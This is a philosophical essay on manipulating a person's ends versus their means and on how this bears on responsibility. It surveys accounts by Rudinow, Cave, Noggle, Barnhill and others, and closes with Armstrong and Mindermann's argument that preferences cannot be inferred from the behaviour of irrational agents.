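# Manipulating an agent's ends or its means, and who is responsible for what the agent does

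## Ends, means and the senses of responsibility

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do what one wants without forcing them or reasoning with them honestly. Moral philosophers ask what it is, why it is wrong when it is wrong, and who is responsible for an act that a manipulator brought about. A manipulator can change what a person wants, or change how she pursues what she already wants, usually by getting her to believe something false. Philosophers have used this difference both to define manipulation and to assign responsibility. Until recently, though, few of them studied everyday manipulation in its own right. It came up mostly in medical ethics, where many writers hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and in the debate over free will, where the word has a more extreme meaning.

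### Ends and means

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental end is something she aims at only because it serves a further end. Her means are the acts by which she pursues an end, together with her beliefs about which acts will work. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and so has reason to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around other smokers. Those two steps are means to the end of giving up smoking, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. If she wants to give up smoking for her health, then giving it up is an instrumental end, and health is her final end, supposing she wants it for nothing further.

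A person can want the same thing both as an end and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The child's welfare still counts as a final end for him, because part of his desire for it depends on nothing else.

In ordinary speech "means" often refers to tools or money. Philosophers mostly use the word for what a person does with them, and they define it broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an act is a means if it causes the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or if it is part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. The encyclopedia's entry on desire uses the word more narrowly, treating holding one's temper out of a wish to be civil as an instance of civility, not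 a means to it. The broader usage suits the study of manipulation better because people can be wrong about what counts as civil as well as about what causes what, and a manipulator can exploit either mistake.

Beliefs belong among the means because they determine which acts an agent chooses in pursuit of an end. The entry on instrumental rationality describes a drinker who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and intends to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. The drinker's end is ordinary, and the choice is coherent given the mistaken belief. If an enemy had filled the gin bottle with petrol, he would have controlled what the drinker does without changing what the drinker wants.

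Instrumental ends change with beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, a rational person who wants one thing will automatically begin to want a second thing if she comes to think it would make the first more likely. A manipulator can therefore produce a new desire by changing only a belief, so a new desire does not prove that anyone has interfered with a person's final ends.

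How people acquire final ends is much less clear. Psychological hedonists think there is only one, pleasure, and it is innate. On that view, a manipulator using ordinary methods could change only instrumental ends. But a supporter's devotion to an ice hockey team is surely not innate, and he seems to want the team to succeed for its own sake. Michael Smith proposes that reasoning can create final ends, because a person who believes she would want something if she were rational tends to start wanting it. If Smith is right, a friend can change someone's final ends honestly, with a good argument, so changing a person's ends is not in itself manipulation.

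### Manipulation, coercion and persuasion

Manipulation is usually placed between coercion and persuasion. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) gives an example in which two people want Valerie's money. Cody coerces her by telling her to hand it over or die, while Rick, a charity worker, uses persuasion, asking for a donation and explaining why he thinks she ought to help people in need. Both are open about how they mean to get the money. A manipulator neither coerces nor persuades. He might exaggerate the benefits of giving, make her feel disproportionately guilty, nag her, or get her to doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his.

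Influencing someone without offering reasons is not always manipulation. Todd points out that a man who wears cologne on a date is trying to do this, and few people would accuse him of manipulating his date. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, as tricking her, or as putting pressure on her that stops short of coercion. Each has trouble with cases that suit another. For example, trickery accounts don't cover nagging, and pressure accounts don't cover planting a false clue. On Todd's reading, Joel Rudinow held that deception is manipulative only if the deceiver tries to change the target's goals. Joseph Raz's description is broader: manipulation leaves a person's options alone and corrupts the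 way she decides, forms preferences or adopts goals. It fits pressure badly, but it covers interference with both ends and means, and questions about responsibility arise for both.

All of this concerns ordinary manipulation, the kind found in families, offices and election campaigns. Writers on free will usually imagine instead neuroscientists, hypnotists or supernatural beings who reprogramme most or all of a person's values and other attitudes at once, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation calls global manipulation. Todd doubts that the imaginary neuroscientists are being manipulative in the everyday sense, because they operate their victim as an engineer operates a machine and need have no personal dealings with him. His point about the word is fair, but a guilt trip might still do on a small scale what the neuroscientists do on a large one. If global manipulation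 takes away all of a person's freedom, perhaps ordinary manipulation takes away some. Few philosophers have examined the connection.

### Renzo's three routes of influence

Massimo Renzo, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war and self-defence, sorts cases by the point at which the manipulator acts, using examples from war.

A commander places civilians in front of his soldiers while they fire on the enemy. The enemy troops now have a reason not to shoot back, because doing so would harm the civilians. The commander has changed only the circumstances. The enemy troops still care about the same things, and they see the situation as it is.

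Brainwashing child soldiers works differently. Recruiters get a child to believe that members of some minority lack the moral worth that makes it wrong to harm them. The child then fights as the recruiters want because they have implanted values and goals in her, bypassing her capacity to decide for herself. The case is an imperfect test of how implanted ends affect responsibility, because a young child might be excused on grounds of age alone.

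An army can also plant false information. Suppose it lets the enemy find papers that describe a hospital as a munitions factory, and an enemy pilot bombs the hospital. The army has changed what philosophers would call the pilot's apparent reasons, the considerations that seem to him to favour the act, so that they no longer match the reasons he really has. His circumstances and goals are unchanged. The laws of war permit some deception of this kind, including feigned retreats and dummy installations, but prohibit perfidy, such as pretending to surrender. Renzo puts some moral errors in the same category. For example, a manipulator might convince a woman that torturing people as a punishment is consistent with values she already holds.

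The recruiters change the child's ends, and the forgers change the pilot's means. The commander with his human shields instead changes which acts would actually serve the enemy's ends, and he lets the enemy find this out. Renzo doubts that the three cases belong to a single kind, and some writers would not call the use of shields manipulation at all.

A story of Rudinow's illustrates the difference between working on a person's mind and working on their situation. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him on the officer's word. The malingerer deceives the officer but only constrains the psychiatrist, who believes nothing false. Yet the boundary between mind and situation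 is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this story with one about a man who threatens to end a friendship unless his friend does as he wishes. Strictly speaking, he changes her situation, since she can no longer refuse and keep the friendship. But it would be strange to say that he interferes with her mind less directly than Iago interferes with Othello's by dropping a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife.

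Giving someone new values is different from confusing her about what her old values require, but Renzo concedes that here too some cases will be hard to classify. His own example of torture is arguably one of them.

### Causing, being to blame and bearing the cost

"Responsible" has several senses, and a manipulated agent can be responsible in one sense but not another. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if she brought it about, and morally responsible if she is open to praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is open to blame for it. A small child can also cause many things without being morally responsible for any of them. Discussions of moral responsibility usually distinguish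 a knowledge condition, which the person at the switch fails to meet, from a control condition.

A person is liable to a burden, in the sense used here, when others may impose it on her to prevent or repair a harm without wronging her. In the ethics of self-defence, the burden may be injury or death. Many writers in that field base liability largely on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, but one person can be responsible while another is liable.

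Suppose that a man with a grudge wires the light switch of a rented office to an explosive charge in the shop below. A clerk turns on the light, and the shop blows up. Both the clerk and the man caused the explosion, the man less directly, but only the man is to blame. Now suppose that he has disappeared, and that the landlord had promised the shopkeeper to pay for any damage from the building's wiring. The shopkeeper may bill the landlord, though the landlord neither caused the explosion nor did anything wrong. If the man turns up, the landlord may recover the money from him. Renzo's proposed Pre-emption Principle depends on this distinction between liability and moral responsibility, because it lets a manipulator's liability displace that of the person he misled even where her moral responsibility is undiminished.

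### Determinism and compatibilism

Much of the literature on manipulated agents grew out of an older dispute about whether people can be morally responsible if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single possible future, so that, as Todd explains it, someone who knew enough about both could predict everything a person will ever do. Incompatibilists argue that determinism would rule out free will and moral responsibility, because everything anyone does would follow from the remote past and the laws of nature, which nobody controls. Compatibilists hold that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true, and have stressed that a person whose acts have earlier causes may still do what she chooses. Harry Frankfurt added that she acts freely if the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. Global manipulation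 is awkward for this kind of theory, since a skilled enough neuroscientist could install both a desire to rob a shop and the wish to have that desire. Compatibilists may accept that the neuroscientist's victim is responsible, or they may reply that the victim lacks something ordinary people have in a deterministic world, in which case they have to say what it is. Incompatibilists take the awkwardness of both answers as evidence for their side, arguing that nobody chose their genes or upbringing either.

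### A puzzle about excuses

This example gives one act three different histories. Dara burns down a warehouse and kills a man asleep inside. Colm, who wanted the man dead, got her to set the fire.

In one version, Colm shows Dara forged demolition papers and tells her he has searched the building. She thinks she is helping the fire service with an exercise. If she had no reason to be suspicious and was not careless, most people would excuse her, because her ignorance was not her fault and killing anyone was not one of her ends.

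In another version, Colm openly persuades Dara over several months that men of that sort deserve to die, and she sets the fire to kill one. "He talked me into it" is a poor excuse, and people do not usually accept it. But Gideon Rosen has argued that a slaveholder who sincerely thinks slavery permissible is blameworthy only if his moral ignorance is itself his fault, which would require him to have knowingly done wrong at some point. The same reasoning might clear Dara. Others reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility, that wrongdoers of this kind can show ill will through their conduct, and that this is enough for blame whatever they believe about right and wrong. That reply fits ordinary practice better, and it applies best to wrongdoers like Dara, who knew exactly what the fire would do.

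In the remaining version, Colm hires neuroscientists who alter Dara in her sleep. She wakes up wanting the man dead and approving of herself for wanting it. She sets the fire knowingly and wholeheartedly, yet the common reaction is that she is not to blame.

It is hard to find one principle that yields all three verdicts. If Dara is excused whenever the killing is foreign to her own ends, she is excused in the case of the forged papers but not in the case of the neuroscientists, where she wants the killing by the time she acts. If she is excused whenever someone else is the source of her ends, she is excused in the case of the neuroscientists, but it seems that Colm's months of argument should excuse her too.

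## What it takes to manipulate someone's ends

In 1978 Joel Rudinow published one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. His opening proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that a person attempts to manipulate someone if and only if he attempts to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. Because this defines an attempt, a manipulator whose target sees through him has still acted manipulatively. He must be trying to influence her behaviour, so lying to her without wanting her to do anything doesn't qualify. The weakness need not be real, as long as the manipulator thinks it is. Rudinow then dropped pressure from the list. He thought pressure was manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he expects will leave the target unable to resist, which is already a way of playing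 on a weakness.

Rudinow added the condition that a deceiver manipulates people only if he uses the deception to change their goals or give them new ones. He illustrated this with a man who stands at a fork in the road and knowingly directs people to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. In Todd's version, the man gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. He deceives the travellers to influence where they drive, but according to Todd, Rudinow denied that he manipulates them, because he takes advantage of their existing goal of reaching Pinsk without changing it. He changes only their belief about which road will get them there.

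Another of Rudinow's cases, which Barnhill quotes in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, involves no deception. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie and starts nibbling his ear. He protests that he doesn't want to be tempted just now and accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home. She admits it at once. Jones believes nothing false and knows what she is doing. She is playing on a weakness, and if she succeeds, he will want to stay in more than he wants to play poker.

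Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, read Rudinow quite differently. In a footnote he described Rudinow's subject as manoeuvring people into situations where they have few options, and he hesitated to call this manipulation. He thought it differed from real manipulation roughly as herding cattle differs from riding a horse. But his description fits only part of what Rudinow discussed. Rudinow had no doubt that a malingerer he calls Smith had manipulated both the police who bring him to a psychiatric clinic and the officer who admits him. Smith does manoeuvre the admitting officer, but he deceives the police about his state of mind, and Mrs Jones works on her husband's desires. Noggle (2021) later quotes Smith's story in *Manipulation in Politics* and says that Smith changes what the police believe.

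Todd's reading is therefore closer to Rudinow's text. But the admitting officer is still a difficult case for Rudinow. Smith told her in advance that he would make a scene so bad that she would have to admit him, so he doesn't deceive her, and her duty to admit a man the police bring in is hard to describe as a weakness.

### The closed road

Todd objects to the condition about goals by changing the lie. Suppose the man at the fork tells drivers that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk and that they should go to Minsk instead. They turn towards Minsk, and now want to go there. He has apparently changed their goal by deception, so under the condition he should count as a manipulator. Todd, however, thinks that drivers who learned the truth would feel duped but probably not manipulated.

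Rudinow's condition seems easier to defend if it applies only to final ends. A traveler who is willing to settle for Minsk presumably wanted to reach Pinsk for some further purpose, such as selling her eggs or finding a bed for the night. Reaching Pinsk was then an instrumental end, and the lie about the accident replaces it with another instrumental end by changing her belief about the roads. If she instead wanted to see Pinsk for its own sake, perhaps because she was born there, she still wants to see it and will probably try again. Either way, the lie leaves her final ends unchanged, so the revised condition gives Todd's verdict.

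However, requiring a change in final ends is too strict. Iago leads Othello to believe that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Othello already cared about his honour and his wife's fidelity, and on a natural reading of the play, those concerns and the false belief together produce his wish to kill her. Under this requirement, Iago is no more a manipulator than the man at the fork, yet philosophers who write about manipulation keep returning to Iago because he seems such a clear case of it.

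Jones is also a problem case. He already liked poker and sex, so his wife gives him no new final end. She only strengthens one of his ends for the evening. A defender could count strengthening an end as changing it. The account would then cover Jones, and perhaps Othello too, since Iago also inflames his jealousy. But Barnhill describes a baker who puts each fresh batch of cookies in an open window because the smell draws people in from the street. The baker strengthens an appetite just as Mrs Jones does, and hardly anyone would say that she manipulates her customers. It isn't obvious why sexual desire should count as a weakness if a taste for cookies does not.

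So changing final ends is not what makes an influence manipulative. It may still distinguish one kind of manipulation from others, and that distinction could matter a great deal for responsibility even if it doesn't help define manipulation.

Todd suspects that people hesitate to call the lies in the two road cases manipulation because the lies aren't sophisticated enough, an explanation that doesn't involve goals. The liar doesn't need to know anything special about the drivers' situation or psychology, only that people generally trust what others tell them when they see no reason not to. This explains the contrast with Iago, who knows his victim well. It works less well for another of Barnhill's examples, in which someone selling a house bakes cookies before an open viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener. The seller knows nothing in particular about the buyers, but Barnhill still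 considers this manipulation. Todd might disagree, since he is inclined to say that much advertising falls short of manipulation for the same reason.

### Cave on hidden motives

Eric Cave studies a narrower practice, which he calls motive manipulation. He separates a person's concerns from her other motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his terms, concerns are conscious attitudes in favour of something, and the other motives are unconscious. Without using force, threats or fraud, a motive manipulator triggers one of his target's unconscious motives so that she acts differently from how her circumstances and her ranking of her concerns would have led her to act.

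In Cave's example, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a companion who has a buried compulsion to check the stove. Halfway to the theatre, the man triggers the compulsion, and they miss the opening.

This division of motives does not match the division between ends and means. People are usually well aware of their instrumental ends, so many of their concerns are for things they want only as a means. And a compulsion to check the stove may not be an end in any ordinary sense, since the woman need not value checking it. Cave does exclude one kind of interference with means, in which a manipulator uses an unconscious motive merely to get someone to pursue her concerns in a different way. Cave calls this manipulative and perhaps wrong for some other reason, since it leaves her concerns intact. The man at the fork isn't a motive manipulator either, since he relies on fraud. That doesn't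 commit Cave to Rudinow's verdict on him, because Cave never claimed that all manipulation is motive manipulation.

Cave bases his explanation of why motive manipulation is wrong on people's capacity to manage their own concerns by adding, dropping, reordering and acting on them. He thinks others ought not to threaten that capacity, though they are allowed to get in the way of what a person wants. Someone who opens a hot dog stand opposite another vendor's will probably reduce that vendor's profits, which he cares about a good deal, but leaves him as able as before to decide what to care about. Cave thinks the man on the way to the theatre does something worse, because he sets his companion's motives against each other, and such conflicts can cripple a person's ability to run her own life.

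Cave returned to the subject in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, with a case of induced desire from *The Game*, Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. A waitress has shown no interest in Ross Jeffries. He asks her questions that bring back the attraction she once felt for other people. He uses a hypnotic technique to link those feelings to certain gestures, touches and objects, and over the course of his dinner he transfers them to himself. He does this without giving her any reason, true or false, to want him.

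With this case in mind, Cave defines bypassing someone's rationality as changing her motives by a method that prevents her from changing them in response to beliefs which, if true, would give her reasons for the change. He argues that people can reflect on their motives and revise them. In his view, a person can act autonomously without having chosen her motives by some demanding standard of rationality, but others must not have imposed them on her by evading or overwhelming her capacity to reflect. He concludes that people ought to respect that capacity in one another, and that Jeffries fails to respect it. Cave treats this duty of respect as one moral requirement among several, so other considerations can outweigh it. He also points out that versions of it appear in the work of John Stuart Mill, David Gauthier and Christine Korsgaard, who disagree about most of moral theory.

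Giving someone false reasons does not bypass her rationality in this sense. If Jeffries had learned what the waitress liked in men and pretended to have those qualities, he would have produced the same desire through her beliefs, and Cave would not accuse him of undermining her capacity to manage her motives. The same goes for the liar at the fork. On Cave's argument, ordinary deception is therefore a less troubling way to change what someone wants than bypassing her rationality.

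Families, neighbours and accidents impose motives on people all their lives, so one might object that it is odd to complain when a manipulator does the same. Cave replies that an accidental drowning differs morally from a planned one. His reply shows why Jeffries has wronged the waitress, but perhaps not why a desire that came from him should be any less hers than one that came from her upbringing.

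Temptation is a harder problem, as Cave acknowledges. Pat has doubts about staying with Sam and resolves to give up sex for a month to think about it. Sam is charming and affectionate all evening, Pat's arousal overwhelms the resolution, and they have sex. Most people would say that Sam bypassed Pat's better judgement. But Sam triggered a desire that Pat already had and installed nothing new, so Sam hasn't violated the requirement as Cave states it in this later work. Mrs Jones wouldn't have violated it either, for the same reason. Nor, it seems, would the man who didn't want to see the play, since his companion already had the compulsion he made use of.

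### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle's account avoids this gap because it treats manipulating ends and manipulating means alike. He imagines a person as having psychological levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, her beliefs are true and she pays attention to the ones relevant to her situation, her desires match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do, and her emotions suit the circumstances and draw her attention to what is important. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these settings.

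The man at the fork is then a manipulator, because he tries to give the travellers a false belief, even though he leaves their goal alone. Noggle's example of an induced desire is a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. His students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If Skinner saw no reason to be in the hallway, the students had given him a desire that didn't match his beliefs. The trick is also objectionable by Rudinow's criterion and Cave's argument, at least if Skinner didn't know what his students were doing. A therapist might use the same conditioning to help a patient want what she already thinks worth wanting, and Noggle calls that therapy. On his account, a person can change someone's desires by non-rational means without manipulating her.

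Noggle counts temptation as manipulation because the tempter tries to make someone want most what she does not think best. He thinks sulking can be manipulation too. He describes a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel sulks because he would like Chinese. Hansel is trying to get her to give his preference more weight than it deserves on her turn, though he tells her nothing false or even new.

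People disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle has to say whose ideals count. He chooses the manipulator's, so manipulation works like lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who tries to lead another person astray is acting manipulatively even if his ideals are mistaken. Noggle adds that a rule against manipulation would be of little use if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it.

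The philosopher Gillian Brock objected that, by Noggle's definition, an advertiser who uses all the usual emotional tricks manipulates nobody if he sincerely believes in his product. Neither does a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority. Noggle accepts this. He compares the advertiser to someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat and so is mistaken but isn't lying, and he adds that the racist may be doing something worse than manipulating people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna takes the other side and would ask whether the influence really introduces a faulty state of mind, whatever the influencer thinks. Noggle's approach is better for deciding what to accuse the advertiser of, but Hanna's is more useful for describing what has happened to the customer, because a cynical advertiser could have produced exactly the same state of mind.

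Final ends raise a separate difficulty. Cave prefers green to blue for no reason, and he calls this preference non-rational but not irrational. Suppose someone secretly conditions a woman to love green. She has never thought either colour better than the other, so her new preference doesn't conflict with any of her beliefs about what she has reason to do. Noggle's ideal for desires doesn't seem to rule this out, but on Cave's account the conditioning plainly bypasses her rationality. A taste for green is trivial, but a passion for a hockey team may be no better supported by reasons. Noggle could reply that a manipulator who wants anything substantial from her will eventually need her to act against her own judgement, and that his account applies once the manipulator tries to make her do so. But a patient manipulator might avoid this by giving her ends that fit with everything else she thinks.

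Noggle's 2025 book, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, widened the account to define manipulating someone as inducing her to make a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, while pressure induces an akratic choice, which is a choice against one's own judgement of what is best. The encyclopedia reports doubts about whether manipulative pressure always works this way. A parent who buys a phone to end a teenager's nagging may have sensibly judged that the quiet is worth the money. Noggle could say that the teenager has only made refusing more unpleasant and hasn't manipulated anyone, but many parents would disagree.

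### Barnhill's link to self-interest

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. She adds that the manipulator must succeed and must influence the target's mind directly. A father who slips his daughter ecstasy to make her agree to cancel a holiday has done something terrible to her, but in Barnhill's view he hasn't manipulated her.

Barnhill's main addition concerns self-interest, and she reaches it through invented cases about a president. In one, an adviser tells him that a tough decision, such as invading a country, will help him win re-election, and he makes it. By Noggle's test this should be manipulation, because the adviser has encouraged him to be far too selfish about a war, but Barnhill thinks it is not. She does consider it manipulation when, in another case, the vice president flatters the president's image of himself as a cowboy who makes the hard choices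 other men avoid.

Manipulation can be good for the person manipulated. In Barnhill's example, a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient into taking his heart medicine by flirting with him. She concludes that manipulators make people fall short of the ideals in ways that typically aren't in those people's self-interest, or aren't likely to be in the present context. Doing what a flirtatious nurse asks isn't usually a good way to look after oneself, even if it works out well this time. Skinner's students would probably meet this condition too, since people rarely benefit from desires that conflict with their own judgement.

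Barnhill does not think that simply lying to someone is manipulation, so she would say that the travellers to Pinsk are only deceived. She agrees with Rudinow about the case, but for a different reason. She admits that excluding lies may look ad hoc, and answers that lying is so common and distinctive that people have given it its own name and stopped thinking of it as manipulation. That is a reasonable account of how people use the words, but it leaves open whether liars and manipulators do different things to their victims. The definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from her 2014 paper has no exception for lies. Read literally, it would cover the man at the fork, because false beliefs about roads are seldom in a traveller's interest.

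The self-interest clause may also be unnecessary. Barnhill describes the re-election adviser as persuading the president with information and advice, and that alone might explain why he isn't a manipulator. If the adviser had flattered and goaded the president into an obsession with winning, it would be natural to say that he had manipulated him, even if the obsession served the president's interests. Barnhill could treat the obsession as a weakness, since obsessed people tend to harm themselves. But then her verdict would depend on what obsessions usually do to people, which seems strange.

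### The manipulator's reasons

Moti Gorin places the fault in the process of influence rather than in the target's state of mind. The encyclopedia quotes his description of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and he adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. The travellers to Pinsk are reasonable to ask a local for directions and follow them. But the man would send them to Minsk wherever they had reason to go, so on Gorin's definition he seems to be a manipulator.

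The definition can also apply when the person's new end is good. Suppose an uncle needs a crew for his boat, so he takes his niece out only on the finest days, until she loves sailing for its own sake. Everything she enjoys about it is real. But suppose also that he would have worked just as hard to win her over if sailing had been bad for her, and that he knows this. Then her reasons did not guide him, and that may be enough to make him manipulative. Yet neither Cave nor Noggle would find much wrong with her desire or with how she came by it.

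An obvious objection to accounts of this type, raised in the encyclopedia, is that there are many kinds of reasons. Suppose an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. She has a strong moral reason to reveal it, so in one sense the trick moves her towards what she has reason to do. Yet it is surely manipulation, justified or not. Massimo Renzo, who defends a similar account, can deal with this case because he thinks a manipulator can make someone fall short either by getting her to do what she has no good reason to do or by getting her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The terrorist does the right thing, but not to save the people the bomb would have killed.

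Michael Klenk argues instead that manipulators are negligent in how they choose their methods of influence. They don't care whether a method will reveal to the target any reasons to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. The man at the fork chose a lie because it benefits him, and Jeffries chose conditioning because it works, so both are manipulators, even though only Jeffries gave someone a new desire. This also explains the difference between Barnhill's two batches of cookies. The smell in the baker's window gives people relevant information about what she is selling, while the smell in the house for sale does not. But a baker who neither knew nor cared whether her cookies tasted as good as they smelled would apparently be a manipulator too.

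"Negligent" is an odd word for Iago, who works so hard to mislead. Klenk's defenders can answer that someone who carefully hides the truth has also disregarded whether his method reveals any reasons. They will find it harder to deny that the account covers a lot of harmless behaviour, including much of what people do to charm one another. They could accept this and give up the assumption that manipulation is usually bad. Shlomo Cohen, who has his own theory of manipulation, already rejects that assumption because he thinks people could hardly get along without a good deal of manipulation.

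Noggle and Klenk both make manipulation depend partly on the manipulator's state of mind. Suppose another local stands at the same fork and, after checking his map with care, honestly confuses the two roads. He manipulates nobody on either account. But the drivers he sends to Minsk have the same false belief as the liar's victims, still want to be in Pinsk just as much, and had equally good reason to trust him. If the liar's victims have an excuse for ending up in Minsk, these drivers seem to have it too.

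## Telling a changed end from a changed means

The drivers at the fork can explain that they were heading for Pinsk, and nobody would doubt them. Other cases are less clear. A woman who switches brands of tea after seeing an advertisement may have acquired a new desire, a false belief or just a habit, and her purchases would look the same in each case. If her responsibility depends on which of these happened, we need a way to find out before we can judge it.

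### Planners and rewards

The difficulty has a precise form in computer science, where some researchers try to build machines that infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether this can succeed with people who aren't fully rational.

They describe a person in three parts. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each act in each situation a score between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality and biases, including the errors that come from false beliefs. R roughly corresponds to her final ends, and p to the way she pursues them.

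A planner p and a reward function R fit a person if together they produce her policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. They prove that every possible reward function still fits, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless. For example, a man who goes to the pub every night may want to be at home, if his planner sends him to the pub whatever he wants.

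Someone who wants to help the man can't choose a safe course of action either. Regret is the difference between the best score possible under a reward function and the score a course of action would get. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, the helper's regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Nothing in the man's behaviour rules out that this reward function is his.

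### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits may not rule out far-fetched ones like the story about the pub. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function, and they argue that some absurd explanations are simpler by this measure than the sensible one.

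Several absurd explanations fit a person's behaviour. She might want nothing and merely do what she does. She might be perfectly rational and want, in each situation, exactly the act she performs, which scores 1 while every other act scores 0. Or she might always do what she wants least, so that her wants are the reverse of what her behaviour suggests. Given her policy, a programmer could write any of these explanations in a few extra lines. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because it can be used to generate the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any that fit.

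A sensible explanation has to contain much more than the absurd ones. Thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for something, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what a shopper really wants would have to separate her taste for chocolate from the effect of the number, and do the same for all her other biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that such an account must be longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that people have tried for centuries without finding a short method for inferring someone's ends from her behaviour.

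Simplicity also fails for a reason that doesn't depend on this argument. If we reverse both halves of the sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what she seemed to want and pursues it in the opposite way, the reversals cancel out and the behaviour is the same. Adding two minus signs to a program makes it barely more complex, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues health competently from someone who pursues illness incompetently.

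There is a technical loophole, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, which seems fair, since inventing one would require already knowing which explanation is sensible. They also find that penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't help.

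People may still have ends, and it may still be possible to know what they are. People constantly attribute ends to one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share some assumptions about what human beings are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't have come from observation alone.

### An advertisement and a change of brand

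Suppose Ruth has bought Harbour tea for years because Harbour pays its growers well. She then sees an advertisement for Summit, which pays its growers badly, and buys Summit from then on.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative advertising in an appendix. They imagine two copies of the world that differ only in a switch, which is on if somebody has interfered with a person. She behaves as usual when the switch is off, but when it is on she behaves like someone perfectly pursuing a reward function that the manipulator has chosen. In Ruth's case, the switch is on if she has seen the advertisement.

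One explanation that fits is that Ruth is rational throughout, but her reward function favours Harbour before the advertisement and Summit after it, which is how the model represents a change of ends. Another is that her reward function favours Harbour all along, but the advertisement has overridden her planner, so she would now buy Summit whatever she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann add a hybrid in which her reward function changes and the advertisement also overrides her planner, by coincidence making her do what the new reward function favours. They rule out only the combination in which she is rational and favours Harbour throughout, because then she would still be buying Harbour.

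They leave out false belief, which is probably the most common way for an advertisement to mislead people. Perhaps the advertisement showed cheerful tea pickers, and Ruth concluded that Summit paid them better. The table leaves out the hybrid and scores each tea by Ruth's reward function.

| Explanation | Harbour and Summit before | Harbour and Summit after | How Ruth chooses after the advertisement |
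|---|---|---|---|
| New end | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | She picks the tea with the higher score |
| False belief | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | She picks the tea she wrongly thinks has the higher score |
| Override | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | She picks Summit whatever the scores |

In every row, Ruth would buy Harbour before the advertisement and Summit after it. A false belief and an override would lead to different purchases if she had different ends. If she cared only about price, for example, a false belief about wages wouldn't affect what she bought, but an override would. Since she doesn't have those ends, we can't tell a false belief from an override by what she buys.

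Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that function. If Ruth has a false belief or an overridden planner, she loses one point each time she chooses a packet of Summit over a packet of Harbour, or twenty points over twenty packets. If she has a new end, Summit is the best she can buy, so she loses nothing by choosing it. So somebody has to decide what Ruth wants before they can use the definition to tell manipulative advertisements from informative ones.

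It also has no natural starting point. If a shop assistant could have cleared up Ruth's confusion and didn't, he too has caused her avoidable regret, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this counts as overriding. A machine that took over all her shopping and did it perfectly would count as serving her. They admit that their model does not yet include mental integrity or self-determination, which Cave thinks a manipulator violates by bypassing someone's reason.

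### Testimony, discovery and new situations

We could ask Ruth whether her ends changed. If she says that she cares about the growers as much as ever and thought Summit paid them better, most people would believe her, because they assume that people generally know what they want and report it honestly. Without some such assumption, her answer is only more behaviour, and every reward function still fits her behaviour.

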